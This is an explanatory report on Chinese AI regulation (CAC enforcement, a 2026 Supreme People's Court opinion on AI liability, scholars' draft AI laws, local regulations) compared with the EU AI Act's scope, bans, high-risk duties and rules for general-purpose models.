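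The 14,000 products far outnumber the 2,200 services and apps that have completed filing or registration. The two numbers are hard to compare because the 14,000 includes individual agents, and a single platform can host thousands of them. A large unfiled market may also explain part of the gap.

In the second phase, authorities shifted their focus from products to what people publish with them. By early September, they had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Six of the seven groups of cases the CAC publicised concern social media accounts. Some accounts had faked disaster scenes or impersonated celebrities, and others had used AI to give classic novels such as *Journey to the West* lurid new plots. The seventh group covers platforms whose agents produced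 pornography or content harmful to children.

The CAC lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for companies that refused to correct such problems. It doesn't say how often it used each one, and it partly masks the platforms' names. The campaign shows that the rules are enforced, but it provides little evidence of how severe the penalties usually are.

Mills reports that in April the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders to three well-known products over missing labels: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI. App stores also do some of the checking. According to the CAC, Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store during the first phase. An unfiled app could therefore lose its distribution before any official examined it.

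### The Supreme People's Court on AI disputes

Administrative rules set out what a regulator can demand, but they rarely settle who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, addressed that question on 7 September 2026 in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), an opinion of 24 articles that took effect the same day. The court based the opinion on existing statutes, including the Civil Code.

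The opinion is a judicial policy document. It ranks below statutes and formal judicial interpretations and creates no new law, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Judges across the country will still tend to follow it.

Its central rule is that liability for harm involving AI depends on fault unless a statute sets a different rule. The claimant usually has to show that the developer, provider or user acted wrongly. To judge fault, a court considers how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. It also considers how far the user could foresee and control the damage. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability while the industry is young.

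In a Hangzhou case, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its output was not a promise by the company. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report also cited a ruling in favour of a developer that had exercised due diligence and caused no actual harm, according to SCMP.

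For chatbot output that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the opinion adapts a rule for internet platforms. The injured person notifies the provider, supplying initial evidence and proof of identity, and the provider becomes liable if it doesn't act promptly. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, argued that a provider can't foresee every prompt or review every answer in advance but can respond once it knows of a problem (Cheng, 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*).

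The court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, said that judges may also hold a company liable for ignoring an obvious infringement, even if no one has notified it. This warning appears in People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), but the opinion has no separate article on it. Because fakes spread quickly, victims can ask for an injunction. For example, a person shown in a fabricated sexual video could ask a court to order both the user and the AI provider to act before the damage grows, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

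Under the opinion, developers can generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. They need consent where the law requires it because the use would greatly affect that person's rights. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how sensitive the information is and what the person could have expected when publishing it.

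The rules on evidence are less favorable to developers. In a copyright case, the claimant must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that it closely resembles the protected work. China Youth Daily reports that a developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Cheng points out that if a party withholds evidence without good reason, the judge may accept the other side's account of what that evidence would have shown. Fault is hard to prove from outside a company, so these rules could matter as much to claimants as the liability standard.

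### Relief for open-source developers

The court also allows judges to find a developer not liable when someone else uses the developer's code modules to infringe rights, provided the developer released the modules for AI development free and open source and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. In its commentary, the court reasons that such developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users, as An (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*.

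Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, thinks the clause eases the worries of those who publish, contribute to and manage open-source projects. Zhao also thinks it recognises the legal effect of open-source licences, according to Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026).

In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) is less sure that China's best-known models qualify. You Yunting examined the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found general disclaimers of responsibility but no account of risks such as hallucination or deepfakes. The court wants developers to explain what could go wrong.

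You's conclusion depends on looking for the explanation in the licence. The opinion calls for a public explanation but doesn't specify the document, so a technical report or a model's web page might be enough. The clause's reference to "some code modules" needed for AI development is a harder problem. A judge could decide that this doesn't include a complete set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers of complete models would then depend on a more general sentence, which directs courts to grant "appropriate" relief after weighing the licence, safety measures and disclosure.

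### The gaps Chinese lawyers identify

The rules' low legal rank limits how courts can use them and how large a fine they can set. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use the 2023 interim measures as evidence of the care a company should have taken, but can't decide a copyright dispute directly under them. Under a 2021 State Council notice, a fine created by a departmental rule generally can't exceed 100,000 yuan, the maximum in the recommendation rules. To impose a larger fine, regulators need a violation of a higher-ranking law.

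The rules also overlap, so one chatbot can require an algorithm filing, a model filing and labels under several texts. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) argued that a service like ChatGPT both produces content and acts as a platform for it, and must therefore meet the content duties of both producers and platforms. Different authorities enforce the various laws. Procuratorate Daily describes one case in which police penalised a training-data company for processing facial data without assessing the effect on privacy, and another in which prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model could generate demeaning images of soldiers.

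Overlap between agencies can help, since one may notice what another overlooks, but for a small company it mainly means more forms and several officials to satisfy. It also doesn't guarantee full coverage. Procuratorate Daily warns that when each department regulates its own area, risks that cross those areas can be missed.

Training data is the least settled subject. The interim measures forbid providers from infringing intellectual property rights, but leave open whether training on a copyrighted book without permission is an infringement. Some Chinese publishers now print a notice in their books forbidding AI training, but its legal effect is uncertain.

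The Supreme People's Court considered whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works without permission, but left the question open. According to An, supporters compared such training to human learning and argued that developers couldn't realistically get permission from millions of scattered authors. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce the works they were trained on or generate competing ones, and that the Copyright Law's exceptions don't cover training. The opponents have the stronger argument under the current law, because judges can't easily add an exception that lawmakers left out. The supporters' arguments work better as reasons to change the law. The court also left open whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted, and for now plans to guide judges on both questions through reference cases.

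Lawyers also disagree over how to divide liability along the supply chain. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, told Procuratorate Daily that developers shape a model's output by choosing its data, designing its algorithms and filtering its answers. On this view, they help create the content, so rules for passive internet platforms fit them poorly. The court stressed what a provider can't know in advance and reached a different result. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether general influence over a model should count as fault for a particular answer.

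Under the opinion, judges are to match liability to each party's control and duty of care, but no party's share is fixed. This leaves liability uncertain for the 955 registered apps that run on another company's model. The app's owner can filter questions and answers but usually can't retrain the model, while the model's developer can retrain it but may never see how the app uses it. If such an app's output defames someone, a court will have to work out who could have prevented it, and the two companies' contract may not bind the victim.

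## Scholars' drafts and local regulations in China

Chinese scholars have published complete but unofficial drafts of a national AI law, and cities and provinces have been writing their own AI regulations. Local regulations become binding once a local people's congress passes them, but only within that city or province. The drafts and the regulations both give a much more detailed picture of what a national law could contain than the State Council's plan does.

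The earliest draft is a "model law" by a team under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. The team published version 1.0 in August 2023, soon after the State Council first listed an AI law. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out in April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

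A month before version 2.0, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a longer text of 96 articles, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Its first author, Zhang Linghan, teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law. Another of the seven authors, Zhao Jingwu, later welcomed the Supreme People's Court's clause on open-source developers.

Zhejiang University's law school and three partner institutes released the newest draft on 24 September 2026. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the team visited more than 20 companies, spoke to ministries and cut the text from 174 articles to 99.

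Scholars disagree about much of this. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), published in a Beihang University journal, collects essays by authors of both earlier drafts. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster AI legislation but still disputed its aims, structure and specific rules. Scholars at CASS disagree too, and one of them, Zhi Zhenfeng, wants sectoral rules first.

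### How the negative list works

A negative list (负面清单) names the restricted items and leaves everything else under lighter rules. In the model law, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives in English, a new National AI Office would write and regularly update the list. The office would consider how important an AI product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would result if someone attacked, altered or misused it.

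A company would need a permit before developing a listed product or offering it to anyone. Only a company established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge could apply. It would also need specialist staff, a quality management system, ethics review, emergency procedures and enough funding. The office would check the papers within 10 working days and decide within 45 days, or 55 with an extension. It would have to explain a refusal in writing. The company would have to apply again if it later changed the technology, the use or the group of users in a way that altered the risks.

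Providers of unlisted products would only have to file with the regulator. Within 10 working days of launch, they would send their contact details, the type of algorithm, the area of use and their own safety assessment. If the papers were complete, the regulator would have to issue a filing number within 30 working days.

Filing would therefore be easier than it is today for makers of public chatbots, who in practice wait for approval, but it would also be far more common. A company that sells a tool for predicting bread sales to bakeries doesn't have to file it now, because the tool can't shape public opinion. The model law has no such test, so the company would have to file. Chatbot makers might gain less than the filing clause suggests, because the model law keeps any safety assessments that other national rules require.

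How strict the system is depends almost entirely on what the office puts on the list. A list limited to a few uses in power grids and weapons research would barely affect most developers, but if it included large language models, every leading Chinese developer would need permission to train its next one. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, made a similar point in DigiChina's forum on the model law, calling the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high-risk.

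The current rules mostly don't apply to a generative model until the public can use it. Requiring a permit for development would close that gap, which would help if the danger arose during training or internal testing. But the office would have to judge the application before the model was trained, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, would have further duties whether or not their models were on the list. Each would have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, publish a yearly social responsibility report and stop serving customers who seriously broke the law. The draft does not define a foundation model. Version 2.0 also combined a negative list with filing, according to MLex.

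### Designating critical AI

Under the draft by Zhang and colleagues, regulators would designate certain systems as "critical AI" rather than require permits. They would notify the provider, which would have seven working days to register. The category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size and use. Those levels would be set later.

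Companies with critical AI would have to assess its risks at least once a year, name a person responsible for its safety, tell users about any risks found and prepare for emergencies. Other companies would have to assess their products before launch, but could do so themselves. No company would need state permission unless another law required a licence. The weakness is that a dangerous system could be in wide use before a regulator designated it.

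This draft protects individuals more than the model law does. If an AI decision significantly affected someone's interests, that person could demand an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new one involving a human. Employers couldn't dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI, and courts and government agencies could use its output only as a reference.

It also answers the copyright question that the Supreme People's Court left open in 2026. Developers could train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they used them for a different purpose, didn't interfere with their normal use and didn't unreasonably harm the owner. They would also have to mark the source conspicuously. Developers may be able to do this for a model trained on a licensed photo archive, but it is hard to see how they could do it for one trained on billions of web pages.

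A separate article deals with "general AI", which the authors define as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. Developers would have to keep it safe through "value alignment" (training a system to act in line with human values) and regular assessments, and report the results to regulators. By 2026 ordinary chatbots fit that definition, so a duty that looked like a precaution for the future would apply to much of the industry.

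### Matching the system to the task

The Zhejiang draft separately grades an AI system's autonomy, its "cognitive maturity" and the impact of its task. Autonomy has four levels, from assisting a person to acting independently. Cognitive maturity also has four levels and covers accuracy, resistance to unusual inputs, the ability to correct errors and whether a human can take over. The task's impact can be low, general or high. The project's leader, Sun Xiaoxia, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch among the three.

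Sun gives the example of medical imaging, where an AI system may analyse ordinary scans quickly and well but reason poorly about rare diseases. A law that graded systems only by field of use would put both tasks under "medicine", whereas the Zhejiang approach would let the system handle routine scans and leave difficult cases to doctors. A system that performed badly could also be used for simpler work instead of leaving the market.

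Under the draft, a task is presumed high-impact if it concerns health, personal freedom, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education, employment, social security, law enforcement or public safety, or if it could significantly affect many people. Some applications would be illegal to develop, deploy or use, regardless of level. For the rest, the company would assess a specific version of the system for a specific use and setting, and reassess it when the system or task changed.

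This is the most precise of the three designs and probably the hardest to apply. The levels produce 48 possible combinations, and Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Without an agreed test, two assessors could place the same system on different levels.

Companies had complained about duplicate compliance work, too many steps before launch and the burden on small firms. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responds to all these complaints while protecting users' rights. The fit assessment might reduce duplicate work, since Sun describes it as a common basis for grading, market access and liability. Companies could then use one assessment where they now prepare separate papers. The steps required before launch would also depend on the task, so a small firm with a low-impact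 product would face fewer of them.

The duty to reassess could reduce the savings for small firms. A developer that updates its model every month could face a new assessment each time, and a large company can spread that cost over many more customers. The savings therefore depend on how big a change must be to trigger a reassessment.

### Regulators, liability and open source

| | CASS model law 1.0 (2023) | Zhang and colleagues' draft (2024) | Zhejiang draft 1.0 (2026) |
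|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, provision and use in mainland China, plus foreign activity affecting China | Same, except research, personal use, military use and free open-source AI | Covers development, deployment and use |
| Risk grading | On or off the negative list | Critical or not, within a wider grading system | Capability, cognitive maturity and task |
| Strictest duty | Permit before development or provision | Registration and yearly assessment | Ban on certain applications |
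| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing ministries, with a coordinating body | Not reported |
| Liability | Company must prove it was not at fault | Company must prove this for critical AI only | Linked to the fit between system and task |
| Largest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of yearly revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly revenue | Not reported |
| Open source | Support, but no exemption | Outside the law | Not reported |

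A single National AI Office would give companies one agency to deal with, which might reduce the overlap among agencies that Chinese lawyers criticise. But the model law makes this office responsible for both developing and controlling AI, so it would have to restrain the industry it was meant to promote. Zhang and colleagues keep the existing ministries and add a body to coordinate them. This would require less reorganisation and disturb fewer officials, but it would preserve much of the present overlap.

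All three drafts would let the state do more than current departmental rules allow. A fine of 50 million yuan, about $7.5 million, is 500 times the usual limit for fines created by such rules. Under the model law, a decision in a national security review would be final. In Zhang and colleagues' draft, a clause among the measures supporting the industry would let a provincial regulator hand a computing centre to another operator if serious risks arose.

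The two earlier drafts offer similar help to developers. Both promise public computing power, more open government data, funding, and priority for safe products in government purchasing. Both also include regulatory sandboxes and reduced penalties for companies with effective compliance systems. Zhang and colleagues add tax credits and a promise of affordable computing power for small firms. Almost none of these clauses sets an amount or a deadline, so a ministry could satisfy most of them with a modest programme.

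Both drafts are stricter on company liability than the Supreme People's Court was in September 2026. The model law would presume that a company was at fault if it had breached its duties and caused damage. The company would then have to prove that it was not at fault, whereas the court usually requires the claimant to prove fault. This change would mainly help people who can't find out what happened inside the company that harmed them.

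The drafts differ most sharply over open source. Under the model law, anyone who offers AI to the public is a provider, even if they charge nothing, so a laboratory that released a free model would have to file it. Zhang and colleagues exclude "free and open-source AI" from their whole law, without defining the term or limiting how capable such a model may be.

That exclusion was generous in 2024 and would be more so now that several of China's best-known models can be downloaded. A model could be powerful enough to count as critical AI and still escape the law because its developer had released it for free. The court's later relief for open-source developers is narrower. It requires a public explanation, which gives developers a reason to study the risks before release.

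### What the drafters took from the EU

The drafts share several features with the EU AI Act. They impose heavier duties on riskier systems, and the two earlier ones apply to companies abroad and tie fines to turnover. The model law also requires listed systems to have technical documentation, logs and human control, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Zhang and colleagues, like the EU, use computing power as one criterion for identifying the most important foundation models.

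Some of the 2024 draft's similarities to the EU AI Act come from earlier Chinese law. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law already set fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, the same ceiling as in the draft. Several duties on content, such as upholding "socialist core values", also come from existing Chinese rules.

The drafts differ most from the EU AI Act in who classifies AI systems. The EU lists high-risk uses in the Act and lets many providers check their own systems. The model law leaves the list to an office, which would also issue the permits. In the 2024 draft, the regulator also decides which systems are critical. Chinese companies would have less work classifying their products but also less certainty, since an official could change the classification. The Zhejiang team departs from the EU approach for another reason. Sun thinks a fixed category can't show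 whether a particular system is reliable enough for a particular task.

Both earlier drafts also allow China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against its AI industry. The law would then serve trade policy as well as safety.

Other scholars warned against copying the EU too closely. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), Xu and Zhang recommend a law with general rules followed by specific ones, and duties that vary with the setting in which a company uses AI. They also want a clear minimum level of safety, so that officials don't treat everything as a security problem and hold back the industry. This proposal is close to what officials mean by "healthy development", but it leaves open who would set the minimum.

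### Local regulations

Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted China's first local AI regulations in 2022. Their titles refer to promoting the industry, but both also classify AI applications by risk. High-risk applications require an assessment in advance and a system of risk warnings. Medium- and low-risk applications need only disclosure in advance and supervision afterwards, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026) in Liaowang, a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua.

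Many more provinces and cities began work on AI regulations in 2026. By mid-October, Guangzhou's draft was about to go to its third review. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first review, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had finished public consultations.

The newer drafts still combine promotion with graded control. They bring together duties such as safety assessments, ethics review, algorithm filing and labeling, which are otherwise spread across separate national rules. They generally follow the 2022 approach to high-risk and lower-risk uses, but put more weight on where a company uses the system. Nanjing and Hangzhou add trials within set limits for products whose risks nobody yet understands. For instance, a company might test a new care robot in a few homes before the city decides which duties apply.

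| Place | Notable provisions in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Companies must explain algorithmic decisions in health care, finance, justice and public administration to affected people who ask |
| Hangzhou | A chapter on open source; records and explanations when government uses AI in decisions; action against abusive layoffs carried out in the name of AI |
| Nanjing | Monitoring of AI's effects on employment; limited trials of new products |
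| Suzhou | Support for robots, self-driving cars, drones and drug development |
| Xiamen | Government-appointed AI specialists who advise companies on site |
| Guangdong | Support for the "token economy", named after the units of text by which AI services measure and charge for use |

Hangzhou's draft goes furthest on open source. It would introduce a liability exemption for open-source data and grade safety assessments by risk, according to the local newspaper 每日商报 (*首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节*, 2026). The city also wants flexible supervision that would "moderately" expand the fair use of copyrighted training data. It can tell its own officials to be lenient, but an author could still sue under the national Copyright Law, which the city can't change.

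The promotional duties in these texts deserve some scepticism. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation required the government to publish lists of public tasks for which it wanted AI products. When the city's legislature inspected the results, it found that officials had to some extent been better at publishing the tasks than at getting products into use. Liaowang reports that the city later included the legislature's suggestions in new policies, which shows that a promotion clause can have an effect when someone checks on it, even without a fine.

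People involved in local lawmaking told the magazine that they need national rules on who is liable for AI, on citizens' rights and on matters that cross provincial borders. Local differences can also raise companies' costs, which is one of the better practical arguments for a national law. For example, a company that sells the same medical tool in Jiangsu and Guangdong might have to meet two sets of rules on explanations.

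### How well such drafts predict national law

In the best-documented precedent, a government office asked a CASS team to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The official project then stalled for years. By the time it resumed in the late 2010s, technology and other laws had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Graham Webster notes in DigiChina's forum that other scholars' drafts have fed directly into official ones, so this one failure is not enough to judge how often such drafts succeed.

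The scholars' AI drafts are already becoming outdated. The Zhejiang draft grades a system partly by the tools it can use and how long it can work unattended, both of which are very important for AI agents. The 2023 model law has no comparable scale. If official drafters take several more years, they may have to replace much of the Zhejiang draft too.

Scholars' ideas can also take effect without an AI law. Zhang and colleagues proposed a notice rule for harmful AI output in 2024, and the Supreme People's Court adopted a very similar one in 2026. The court may have borrowed from the draft, or both may have adapted the existing rules for internet platforms. The similarity suggests that proposals built on familiar Chinese law have better prospects than proposals for entirely new institutions.

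Local rules have had somewhat more success than scholars' drafts in shaping national rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards. But standards are easier to change than statutes, and the national road traffic law does not yet reflect the rules for self-driving cars.

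Agreement among these texts is weaker evidence of what a national law would contain than it would be if they had been written independently. The Zhejiang scholars wrote their draft while also working on Hangzhou's, and other cities are copying from Shenzhen and Shanghai as well as from the same national rules. Still, a national law would probably include some version of graded duties and limited trials, since both appear in nearly all the texts and fit what officials have said they want.

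The negative list is less likely to be included in the planned law. It would require a new office and a permit system, which go well beyond the narrow general law that Wang Hongyu outlined in 2024. Such a law could include a short list of particularly dangerous uses, but permits for developing any large model would be much harder to reconcile with it.

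## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses lists to restrict AI, as the CASS model law does, but the Act is already in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) originally had 113 articles, and the Digital Omnibus on AI made 43 sets of changes to it in July 2026. Companies already have to obey its bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

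### Whom the Act covers

Coverage under the Act depends mostly on where people use an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* explains that the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If a firm in Singapore uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Paris, the Act covers the firm even though the software never runs in Europe. China's interim measures on generative AI apply to a foreign company only if the public in mainland China can use its service.

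The Act also covers systems that companies build for their own use. A bank that develops a tool to rank its job applicants is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system in the EU. China's interim measures would exempt such a tool.

The software must count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify. A formula that rejects every applicant without a degree is therefore not AI, although its effects on people may be just as harsh as a trained model's. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider first determines whether its system is AI and then considers the system's intended purpose.

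The Act has fairly wide exemptions for research. It doesn't apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also doesn't cover research and testing before a product's launch, except testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable system and test it internally, much as it can in China. The exemption is somewhat narrower for the largest models, because a developer that plans to release one must notify the Commission once it knows that training will cross a set threshold. The Act also exempts private, non-professional use and military and national-security systems.

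According to the text that DATUREX reproduces, the Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Most of the Act's duties fall on those categories, so the exemption gives open-source developers little relief. The blanket exemption in the 2024 draft by Zhang Linghan and other Chinese scholars would go much further.

### Bans, listed uses and everything else

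The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. At the top are nine prohibited practices. Eight have applied since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from their profile alone
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
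- recognising emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

Most of these bans have conditions. Manipulation, for instance, is illegal only if it distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so ordinary persuasive advertising remains lawful. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

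The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts it as one practice, although the Omnibus sets it out in two clauses. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if it hasn't installed reasonable safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without much technical work. A person or firm using the system breaks the ban only if they set out to make such material.

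This test matters for general image generators, whose makers don't intend such use but can easily foresee it. They can comply by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the safeguards required depend on the state of the art, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. They also depend on how a developer releases its system. That helps open-source developers, who lose control of a model once others have downloaded it, but courts will have to decide how much those developers should have done before release.

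An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment. These laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only if they fall within these areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. A Chinese office writing the model law's negative list would have far more freedom.

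The next tier covers the transparency duties in Article 50, which can also apply to high-risk systems. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a publisher takes responsibility for it. In an example from Yicai, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements now has to put up a notice.

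China also requires a visible label on most AI-generated content. The EU requires a visible disclosure only in certain cases, so a novelist or an advertiser can publish much AI-generated material without one. This suits legitimate users better, but readers must rely more on software to detect the marks. Yicai reported that by August more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to apply the marks.

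For all other AI, such as that in spam filters and most video games, the Act only requires companies to take steps to help their staff understand the AI they work with.

### How a listed use escapes the high-risk label

A use in Annex III is not automatically high-risk. Under European Commission's *Article 6*, a system escapes the label if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also do one of four things:

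| Permitted task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming applications by type |
| Improving work a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a completed report |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews them | Flagging a teacher whose marks suddenly differ from their usual ones |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating documents before an official reads them |

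A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's traits, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Most of the tools that worry critics therefore cannot be exempted from high-risk status, because software that scores applicants or borrowers nearly always profiles them, even if a person makes the final decision.

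The provider applies the test itself. It must write down its reasoning before launch, show it to an authority on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database form by removing the summary of reasons and the list of countries where the provider sells the system. Outsiders can still see that a provider has exempted itself and which condition it relied on, but journalists and researchers can no longer check its reasoning without a regulator's help.

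Companies have also had to wait for guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. The Act gave the European Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, consultation on a draft was still open until 23 July.

### From risk assessment to monitoring after sale

A company that wants to sell software for marking university entrance exams, a use listed in Annex III, must start with a risk management system and maintain it for as long as the product is in use. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, both when universities use the software as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. It must then reduce those risks and test the software against measures it chose in advance. Because many candidates are under 18, it must also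 consider how the software could affect minors in particular.

The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If nearly all the sample essays came from native speakers, the software might mark down other candidates for harmless differences in style. The company must look for such biases and correct them. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose only if it can't find the biases any other way, and it must delete the data afterwards.

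The company must then document the software's design, data, testing and limits in a technical file and keep the file for ten years. The software must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what went wrong, and the company must give universities clear instructions.

The Act requires human oversight to be possible in practice, so an examiner must be able to understand the software's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override a mark and stop the system. It also requires attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Addressing this bias is harder than providing a stop button, because an examiner with 400 scripts to check in a day could have every power the Act requires and still approve each mark without reading the script.

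The software must also be accurate, robust against errors and secure against attack. The Act sets no minimum scores, whereas China's standard for generative AI sets exact pass rates. Under the Act, the company chooses suitable measures of accuracy and declares the results in its instructions. A general rule like this suits products as different as exam software and credit scoring, but two companies can reasonably disagree about what it requires.

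Before the sale, the company carries out the conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, it checks its own quality management system and technical file. An outside body must assess biometric systems unless the company has fully applied the relevant standards, and products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety laws. The company then signs a declaration that the software meets the Act, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in the EU database. A substantial change to the system later requires a new assessment, unless the company planned and documented the change at the outset.

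After the sale, the company must collect information on how the software performs and fix or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. The company normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

Universities, as deployers, must follow the software's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A candidate who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can ask the university to explain the software's role in it, though this right will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national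 body that checks products on sale.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If a university uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams, it has created a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. A maker can therefore avoid this obligation through its terms of use, leaving the customer with duties it may lack the information to meet.

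Harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are meant to make phrases such as "sufficiently representative" specific enough to apply. If a company follows them, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duties. But the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. At the time of that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. China clarified its own vague duties faster, publishing pass rates the year after its interim measures took effect.

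### General-purpose models

Sorting AI by use works poorly for models with many uses, so the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Their providers have had four basic duties since August 2025: keeping technical documentation for the AI Office, giving companies that build on the model the information they need, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

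The copyright duty gives authors more protection than they have in China, where the effect of a notice forbidding AI training is uncertain. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. The Act requires model providers to find and respect such reservations, even if they trained the model outside Europe.

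Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough that their failures or misuse could harm health, safety or society across the EU.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and then by six:

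training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

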